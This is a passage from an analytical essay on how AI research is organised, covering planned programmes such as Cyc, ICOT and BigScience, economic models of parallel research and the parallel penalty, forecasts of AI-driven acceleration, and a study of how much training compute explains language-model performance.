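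Lenat moved the work to a company, Cycorp, which had 54 employees in 2005 and sold services to pay for its research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes how the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. But the system never reached the point where it would learn mostly by itself, even though later estimates put the project's total at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

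Strategic Computing suffered from changing managers, whereas Lenat kept Cyc to the same idea for decades. If inconsistent management had been the main problem with planned AI research, Cyc should have done much better.

A more likely explanation is that planning makes people choose a technical approach early. This does little harm if they already know which approach works, and it saves them from paying for alternatives they won't need. If they don't know, they hire staff, build equipment and make promises based on a guess, which makes it harder to admit that the guess was wrong. ICOT built special machines for logic programs, and Lenat's staff wrote a million statements that were of little use to anyone taking a different approach.

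### A volunteer project in 2022

BigScience tried a different kind of coordination, bringing volunteers together to build a large language model that anyone could use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, organised the project in 2021 and 2022. The resulting model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT.

*BLOOM* (2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project that built the BLOOM language model. The French organisation GENCI gave them time on a public supercomputer. They divided into working groups, each with chairs who organised its part of the project, and only some of the groups worked directly on the model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) also credits the project with a multilingual dataset and new norms for governing and licensing open models.

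Training BLOOM took 384 specialised chips about three and a half months. It had 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was two years older. On a set of English tests from Stanford, it did about as well as the original GPT-3 but worse than newer models from Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its weaker English results were partly a deliberate trade-off, since the volunteers had trained it on 46 human languages rather than mainly on English. They also had less computing power than the largest companies. Google's PaLM, announced three months before BLOOM, had used about six times as much training compute.

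BigScience also chose a model size that soon looked like a mistake. Less than three weeks after training began, Google's DeepMind published evidence that models of this kind were too large for the amount of text they learned from. A smaller model trained on more text would have been better for the same compute. The companies had made the same mistake, so coordination didn't cause it. But the companies could correct it in their next model, while BigScience had organised more than a thousand people around one big training run.

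Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, argue that the project produced far more than its model, including research on law, ethics, data governance and ways of training across many machines. They took part in the project, but their claim is plausible. Volunteers from many countries built a model close to the leading ones of two years before and shared nearly everything they learned, though they didn't show that this was a faster way to reach the frontier.

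### Was the science behind the Manhattan and Apollo projects really settled?

People who favour a national AGI project often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A common reply is that those projects only had to engineer something scientists already understood. Roland and Shiman say roughly this about Apollo, whose spacecraft had more than seven million parts. They think even systems like this can be planned because all the components either exist or are within reach. That seems largely fair, although NASA still took until 1962 to decide how the astronauts would land on the Moon.

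The reply is only half right about the Manhattan Project. Physicists knew by 1940 that a chain reaction was possible in principle, and a team in Chicago produced one in December 1942. But little of the knowledge needed to build a bomb existed when the project started, according to Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011). In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the fissile material needed for each bomb. He expected an answer like 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten.

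Groves and his advisers avoided choosing between approaches wherever they could. They produced both enriched uranium and plutonium, and built plants for two methods of enriching uranium. At Los Alamos, most of the weapon designers worked on a "gun", which fires one piece of fissile material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium from all sides.

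The alternatives saved the project in 1944. Neither enrichment method was producing enough uranium for the gun design, and new samples showed that plutonium was too unstable to use in it, which left the project without a working design for a plutonium bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to concentrate on implosion. In June he had suggested using a third enrichment method, which the project had earlier rejected, to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. The project's leaders realised that they could combine the methods instead of choosing one, so Groves had a plant built for the third. By the spring of 1945 they were using all three in sequence, each enriching the uranium a little further. The implosion bomb worked at its first test in July 1945.

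So a central programme can succeed without knowing the route in advance. It helped that Groves had an enormous budget and treated time as more important than money, and that progress was easy to recognise. Engineers could measure how enriched the uranium was, and they learned from a measurement that the plutonium gun would fail. Nobody in 1983 could measure how far an expert system was from general intelligence, which is partly why ICOT could meet its target for inferences per second without getting much closer to what people wanted. A programme can't always keep several routes open. Ord (2022) points out that some parts of the work on the bomb had multiple routes to success, while in others every step was necessary.

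Strategic Computing offers some support for this view. Stephen Squires, who managed its work on parallel computers, backed several competing designs and gave more money to those that did well. Speed is easy to measure, and the computers improved rapidly, although they remained very hard to program. ICOT and Cyc each put most of their effort into one approach.

### What scattered research achieved in the same decade

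Unplanned research didn't produce machine intelligence in the 1980s either, so it would be unfair to judge the planned programmes only by their promises. The planners largely shared the field's prevailing opinion. Companies and university departments without a central planner were also enthusiastic about expert systems, and most were also disappointed.

This also makes the four failures weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. Three of the programmes were at least partly reactions to the Fifth Generation project, and all four relied heavily on knowledge that people would write down for machines, so they are closer to one experiment run in several countries than to four separate ones.

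Planners who chose a better method would also have faced the shortage of computing power that held back early neural networks. In May 1991, one of the Intel machines that DARPA had helped to fund set a speed record of 8.6 billion operations per second. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 had a theoretical speed several hundred times higher. A planner who had chosen neural networks in 1983 would probably still have had little to show Congress ten years later. As late as 2002, Roland and Shiman wrote that the "new connectionism" of the late 1980s had lost prominence before Strategic Computing ended.

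Nobody can know what researchers would have done with the money if the programmes had not existed. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI. The comparison gives unplanned research too much credit, because the web ran on the internet, which grew out of years of DARPA funding. Robert Kahn was one of the two people who designed the internet's basic protocols.

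## When does parallel research waste effort, and when does it pay?

Economists and philosophers have written about parallel research since about 1960, mostly with industry and the natural sciences in mind. Some ask how much adding people speeds up a search. Others ask how researchers should divide themselves among methods when nobody knows which will work. A field can do badly in one of these respects and well in the other. Ten teams using the same method, for example, may repeat much of each other's work and still be more likely to succeed than five.

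### What extra researchers add

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that many models of AI research still use in some form:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ, the parallel penalty, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the pace by only 1.41, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

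Jones expected λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are ten ideas worth trying and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover about 6.5 of the ideas on average, and twenty will cover about 8.8, only 1.35 times as many. If the first ten had agreed who would try what, they would have covered all ten ideas, but the next ten would have had no new ideas to try. Coordination can therefore raise what a group achieves while making extra people less useful.

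Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, compares research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A manufacturer who doubles every input can always make twice as much of the same product. Two research teams can also do the same work twice, but Trammell points out that a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

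λ can also be low because some work has to happen in order. Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of them join the team, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them, and then start on the next round. A planner could warn two groups of engineers that they were doing the same thing, but couldn't let them run the second round of tests before the first.

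So a low λ doesn't prove that better coordination would speed up research, or that splitting people between labs slows it much. Suppose 200 researchers work in two equal labs that share nothing. If λ is 1, each lab moves at half the pace of a single combined lab. If λ is 0.5, each moves at 71% of the combined lab's pace, because a second hundred researchers would add relatively little.

The value of λ is also hard to estimate from past progress. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ / A^β, which stays steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. When it does, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β, so we can estimate that ratio from historical data but not λ itself.

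Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put this ratio at about 1 for AI. They use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, and assume that research effort roughly triples each year. The ratio would be 1 if λ and β were both 1, or if both were 0.5. But if the number of researchers suddenly doubled, the pace of progress would at first double in the first case and rise by 41% in the second.

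### Paying for more than one method

Richard Nelson made the classic economic case for parallel work in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). He considered a developer who has several possible designs and doesn't yet know what each will cost or how well it will perform. Early work on a design is cheap compared with finishing it, and the developer learns a lot from it. The developer can therefore save money by starting several designs and dropping the weaker ones after the first results.

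Suppose the final costs of rival designs vary independently along the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. The cheapest of two designs should cost about 11% less than the average, and the cheapest of four about 21% less. Each extra design helps, but by less than the one before. Parallel work helps most when the designs differ a lot, early estimates are poor, and the first tests are cheap. The first two conditions held when General Groves built several uranium plants for the Manhattan Project, and he had enough money that the third didn't matter.

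AI labs can often try an idea cheaply on a small model before using it on a large one. This suits Nelson's approach as long as the small test predicts results in the large model. But scale-dependent innovations do little in a small training run, so a lab that chose between ideas using small tests might drop the best one.

A simple example shows the value of a second method. Suppose ten teams can each work on method A or method B. There is a 60% chance that A is workable and a 30% chance that B is, and the two are independent. If a method is workable, each team using it has a 30% chance of success.

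If all ten teams choose A and A is workable, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. A has a 60% chance of being workable, so the overall chance of success is 58%. If six teams choose A and four choose B, the chance of success is 53% with A and 23% with B. The chance that both fail is 0.47 × 0.77, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
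|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 61.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 63.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 63.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 63.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.4% |

The tenth team on A adds little. If A is workable, at least one of the other nine will almost certainly succeed, and if A isn't workable, a tenth team can't help. The exact split doesn't matter much, since anything from five to eight teams on A comes within two percentage points of the best result. That helps research funders, because they will never know the probabilities this precisely.

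Diversity doesn't always help, though. If B had only a 5% chance of being workable, the teams would do slightly better by all staying on A. People who want funders to support an unusual approach to AI therefore have to argue both that few people are trying it and that it has a reasonable chance of working.

### Would competing teams choose the less promising method?

Philip Kitcher studied a similar choice in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined scientists who could look for the structure of an important molecule by two methods. If every scientist chose the method most likely to work, nobody would try the other. Scientists who wanted credit for the discovery would have a reason to try the less popular method, because they would have fewer rivals. Kitcher concluded that ambition could divide scientists between methods better than a pure desire for truth.

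Whether this works depends on how people are rewarded. Suppose the ten teams compete for a single prize, and those that succeed are equally likely to be first. If all ten work on A, each has a 5.8% chance of winning. If one team switched to B, its chance would fall to 5.3%, so it stays on A. Switching would raise the chance that somebody succeeds from 58% to 61%, but the benefit would go to the other nine teams, whose chances would each rise to 6.2%.

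Small changes to the example change the result. If the chance that B is workable were 40%, two teams would choose to move to B, although four would be best. If that chance stayed at 30% but a funder offered a separate prize for each method, two teams would also move, and the chance of at least one success would rise to 63%. The funder might then have to pay for two discoveries when one would have been enough.

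In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin explained that companies tend to choose projects that are too similar, because a company that does something different doesn't receive the whole benefit. Suppose one of two rivals can change its project so that the two succeed together one percentage point less often, without changing either company's own chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds goes up by a full point. But the company already expected half the prize when both succeeded, so its expected winnings rise by only half a percent of the prize, and its rival gains the same amount. If the change costs anything, the company may not think it worthwhile.

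Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, studied how companies choose between problems over time. They found that competition draws too many researchers into the most valuable areas, where problems get solved too soon while other useful problems are left unsolved. When one researcher solves a popular problem, the others have to stop and move to whatever is left, and the winner doesn't bear the loss of the effort they put into it.

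These results support the complaint that competition makes AI labs too alike, although whether the labs have crowded into one method is a separate, empirical question. Unlike one of the ten teams in the example, a large lab can put seven of its own groups on A and three on B, and keep whatever any of them finds. A company with only enough computing power for one big training run is much less able to divide its work this way.

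The results don't show that a real central planner would do better, because the planner in these models knows the probabilities and wants only to maximise the chance of success. The Japanese officials who chose logic programming for the Fifth Generation project didn't have that information. They would have needed to know that there was an alternative worth trying before they could decide how many people should work on it.

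### How much should researchers see of each other's work?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought scientists could coordinate without a planner. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared them to a group of people putting together a very large jigsaw puzzle. He argued that they would do best by working on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fitted a piece, the others could look for the next step it made possible. Giving each person a few pieces to work on alone would fail because hardly any of those pieces would fit together. Having one person direct the others wouldn't help much either, since the group could then do little more than that person could think of.

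Polanyi's method works only if people can see what the others are doing, which rival companies often try to prevent. Even researchers who publish their successes may not publish their failures. This matters in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to The Decoder, but the two METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

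More openness can also harm research. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman ran computer simulations of scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist tested whichever method looked better so far and learned from the results of colleagues they were in contact with. When everyone could see everyone else's results, a few unlucky trials could persuade the whole group to abandon the better method. Nobody would then test it again, so the group never discovered its mistake. Groups with fewer connections were slower but more likely to end up with the better method, because somebody was usually still working on it.

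Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers stopped considering bacteria as a cause until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s. Zollman found that stubborn scientists could preserve diversity just as well as poorly connected ones could. But combining stubbornness with poor connections was harmful, because the group might then take far too long to agree.

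For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. They found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, each had little data, and the two methods were almost equally good. In easier cases, sharing more results made the group faster without making it much less reliable.

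Much everyday AI research looks like the easier case, since a lab can test a small change to its training method many times and measure the effect quite accurately. Keeping those results secret probably slows the field overall. The effect of secrecy is less clear for a completely different method of building AI, where each attempt may take years and the first few will probably do badly. An isolated group can be useful there, although the neural-network researchers kept their unpopular approach alive while publishing their results.

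### What do models of AI research assume?

People who predict how quickly AI could improve itself need to know what happens when many AI systems do research at once, but they have mostly had to assume a value of λ. According to Naam's October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought used an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam writes that Alan Chan and colleagues assumed an even larger effect, in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That would mean a λ of nearly 1.4. In Jones's equation, λ is normally at most 1, because a higher value would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

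*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies an exponent of 0.5 to the computing power that goes into research rather than to the number of researchers. These choices matter a great deal in scenarios with a very large number of AI researchers. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 32 times faster if λ were 0.5, and more than 13,000 times faster if doubling them had the effect Chan and colleagues assumed.

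Some models avoid choosing λ by using the measurable ratio instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same. For that to happen in his model, AI systems must become able to do a larger share of research tasks and must also use less computing power for each task. Both improvements must come fast enough to outweigh duplication and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

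For each kind, Tadepalli estimates a return that combines λ with the other factors, and both returns have to be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. Better information about the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else in the model combined.

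Cunningham and colleagues are somewhat more sceptical. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that, if the ratio λ/β is about 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration once each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. They think the recent figure is at most about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive, following a rise of 16 points on the index.

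Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Those gains would give between 2% and 4% for each point, although the survey covered different people from those at Anthropic. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

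These calculations rely on evidence from a period when human researchers did most of the work. If λ fell as the number of AI researchers grew, the old ratio would be too optimistic. For example, halving λ with β unchanged would double the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to about 31%.

Extra researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a lab doubled its research staff without buying more chips, each researcher would have half as many. Economists have tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results so far are inconclusive.

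### Can thousands of AI agents do research together?

Trammell thinks λ can't stay constant as the number of researchers keeps growing. He argues that there is a limit to how many can do useful work at any given time. Raising that limit requires better ways of dividing up tasks, sharing results and combining them, which he calls parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents working on the same project, are an example.

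The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still apply. If it falls behind them but still improves faster than technology in general, AI progress can still accelerate without limit, but more slowly. If it improves no faster than technology in general, automating research could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely.

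A new copy of an AI agent starts with everything the original has learned, and copies can read each other's code and experimental records without the years of training a person would need. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that even a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

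In the ten-team example, ten teams on method A have a 58% chance of at least one success if their attempts are independent. Ten copies that all try exactly the same thing have the same 18% chance as a single team. Putting six copies on A and four on B would raise the chance to 25%. Real agents are somewhere between independent teams and exact copies, because the same model can produce different answers to the same question.

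Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue on similar grounds that major discoveries are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that think differently than from a single superintelligent agent. Trammell agrees that today's agents are less varied than a human team, but he expects that developers can change this by training copies in different ways.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more doubtful about what large groups of agents can achieve. He accepts that they can get through many problems quickly, but he thinks adding more agents helps much less with problems that are too hard for one. He says the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic gains or worse. With logarithmic gains, going from 100 to 1,000 agents helps only as much as going from 10 to 100.

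This would make it difficult for AI research to speed itself up by running more agents. If each doubling of software efficiency let a lab run twice as many agents, each doubling would add only a fixed amount to the rate of research. But Naam assumes that each doubling takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, so the amount of research needed would eventually grow faster than the lab's rate of research.

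Another of his figures comes from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. That would put λ at about 0.1, but the comparison doesn't quite measure λ, because tokens aren't researchers and an agent that thinks longer before running an experiment might choose a better one. A limited supply of chips could also have kept the number of experiments down.

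Naam also discusses OpenAI's announcement that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in an 88-hour run. He points out that nobody can tell from the number of agents how much the extra ones contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with perhaps 100 agents and see how far they got.

The main weakness in Naam's argument is that λ is about speed, and he agrees that more agents can make work faster. Whether his evidence matters for AI research depends on the kind of work involved. Many agents could work at once on research that consists mostly of separate improvements, but adding copies won't help much if the research needs new ideas that today's agents can't come up with. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick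 only the lower apples on a tree, so extra robots would clear the lower branches sooner but still couldn't reach the top.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wasn't sure how much the argument mattered, because the models keep improving. In the apple-picking comparison, each new model is a taller robot. Naam's conclusions are about copies of today's models, so they could be right for a million copies without settling what a much smaller number of better models might do.

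More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation published in November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to Naam's argument.

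Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation and hadn't seen the full report. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. This is hard to reconcile with Naam's September estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback from AI to AI research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Both could still be right about the present, because AI can double the speed of research without the feedback being strong enough to sustain further acceleration. Anthropic has been getting better models as well as running more of them, so a twofold increase can't be used on its own to estimate λ.

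Trammell suggests a more direct test, in which researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of improvements getting harder to find. Researchers could then repeat the test with better tools for sharing work, to see whether additional agents became useful. METR has already had six AI models try the NanoGPT problem, each with a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. But the models worked separately, so the results don't show how they would have done together.

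## How much of frontier performance does training compute explain?

The scale claim predicts that training compute will explain most of the differences between models, and the scatter claim that it will explain only part of them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found some support for both in data on 809 language models. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but compute explained only about a third of the differences across all the models.

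### From compute to error

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential scaling law for language models in 2020. They measured how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and found that the error falls along a straight line when both error and compute are on logarithmic scales:

log(error) = a + b × log(compute)

Kaplan and colleagues estimate the slope b at about −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the remaining error by about 11%.

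In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind treated the size of the model and the amount of text separately:

error = F + G / N^g + H / D^h

N is the number of parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. F is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and researchers fit the other constants to real training runs. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so training a very large model on too little text wastes compute, as the volunteers who built BLOOM discovered.

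A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times. It doubles every 5.2 months and has grown about 10,000 times in all. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

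Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows about 1.5-fold, which together give roughly the fivefold growth. Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if companies train for longer or put more of their chips into one run, but not indefinitely.

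### What the 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues used models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected it for guessing. Then they fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

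The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The period term is the same for all models released within the same nine to twelve months and represents progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is the same for all models from one company and represents its "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering. The remaining variation is attributed to the individual model.

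Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For a model that scores 40%, this raises the log-odds from −0.41 to 0.38, a score of about 59%. Another tenfold increase would raise the score to 76%. A model that scores 90% would gain only five points from ten times the compute.

We can use the same slope to convert other advantages into equivalent amounts of compute. For a given developer and amount of compute, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. Dividing 0.69 by the slope of 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so shared progress was worth about 7.5 times as much compute. Among the ten major developers, the advantage over small developers was equivalent to anywhere from 2.3 times as much compute for DeepSeek to about 61 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at roughly nine to thirteen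 times, are so uncertain that these developers may have had no advantage.

Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile also used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after allowing for release dates. In log-odds the gap is about 1.27, enough to separate a score of 30% from one of 60%. Some of the gap is deliberate, because companies tune some models for special purposes, and some is probably error in the compute figures. Still, people in one company can share what they know, so secrecy between companies can't be the only reason models with equal compute perform so differently.

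Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. In the full sample, the developer accounted for 14% and the individual model for 47%.

### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

The 80 to 90% figure applies only to the top models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

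| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | About 5,000 times as much compute |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | Worth 7.5 times as much compute |
| Developer | +0.3 | OpenAI's advantage over Meta |
| Individual model | −1.3 | GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B |
| Total (parts are rounded) | +2.5 | Score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% |

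On these figures, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

The percentages come from a slightly different calculation, which divides each model's score, rather than the change in score, among the four terms. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, but these shares depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both numbers with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. A baseline of 10²¹ FLOP would give about 62% and 84%. The changes in the table are more informative because they don't need a baseline.

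OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on LifeArchitect.ai, which estimates it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute grew by a factor of about 600 instead of 5,000. With the same slope, that growth would have added 2.2 to the log-odds, still most of the 2.5 increase, and GPT-4.5 would look less disappointing for its size.

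Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates. The best model in that analysis was DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B. They attribute 1.5 of that difference to compute. However, they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is six times its 671 billion total parameters times its 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion of those parameters for each token.

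Counting only those parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times what Llama 2 70B used. Compute would then explain about 0.5 of the 1.8, and better methods and data would have to explain most of the rest. So the check meant to remove doubtful estimates seems to contain a large overestimate itself. That overestimate may also be why DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficiency, came last among the major developers.

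The slope may be lower for the largest models, too. In the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 instead of 2.9, and shared progress is equivalent to a roughly 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. But errors in the compute figures tend to make a slope look flatter than it is, and the figures are least reliable for the biggest closed models. Compute still looks like the largest single cause of the rise to GPT-4.5, but the data are too uncertain to support a range as narrow as "80 to 90%".

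### What a comparison between models leaves out

Nearly all the models in the study are transformers, so the regression can't measure how much the transformer itself contributed. If transformers make better use of extra compute than older designs did, they make the slope steeper, and the regression counts that part of their contribution as an effect of scale. The same is true of other scale-dependent innovations, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the efficiency gain that researchers have measured. Mertens and colleagues found that the slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the uncertainty was large enough that the rise could be chance.

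Labs are also more willing to pay for a huge training run when smaller ones have convinced them that the method works, and the companies with the most chips can usually afford the best researchers. Part of the apparent effect of compute could therefore be the effect of the good methods used with it.

Counting a model's training compute as parameters times tokens also leaves out the compute used for any larger model that helped train it. Mertens and colleagues illustrate efficiency gains with the smallest models that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, then retraining the smaller model on about 94 billion tokens with the original as its teacher.

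The study's compute figure for Minitron covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as the retraining and more than Google had used for Flan-UL2. It would be unfair to count all of that toward Minitron, since Nvidia could use the original for other purposes, but leaving it out makes Nvidia look much more efficient than it was. Microsoft, the other company with an advantage of about 61 times, also trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Some of the "secret sauce" in these small models is therefore compute used earlier on larger ones.

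Experiments are also missing, though they used far more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than final training runs did. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that companies also use compute to generate artificial training data and to train models they never release. Some of this work produces the better methods that the regression counts as shared progress or secret sauce. A company with few chips would have a harder time finding such methods, even if it could afford the final run.

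### How good can a model be with a given amount of compute?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the best results instead of the average ones. Using scores for several thousand models from 2022 to March 2026, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute (the compute used in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text). They fitted this limit to older models, then checked whether it still held for newer ones.

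On four of six tests, the limit on scores at a given amount of training compute hardly changed, so developers who wanted a better score mostly had to use more compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit was about 56% on MMLU-Pro and about 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

This fits Mertens and colleagues' results. Their term for shared progress was 0.70 for models released between October 2023 and June 2024, and 0.69 for those from the following nine months. All of the 7.5-fold gain on MMLU-Pro had therefore arrived by June 2024.

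The limit kept rising in mathematics. The best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% to 94% on a set of hard problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These models didn't all use the same compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. Zhang and colleagues found that the limit in mathematics rose mainly among models trained with a lot of compute. They also found that models that had only been pre-trained were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. Much of the mathematical ability therefore seems to come from later training, which their compute figures don't include.

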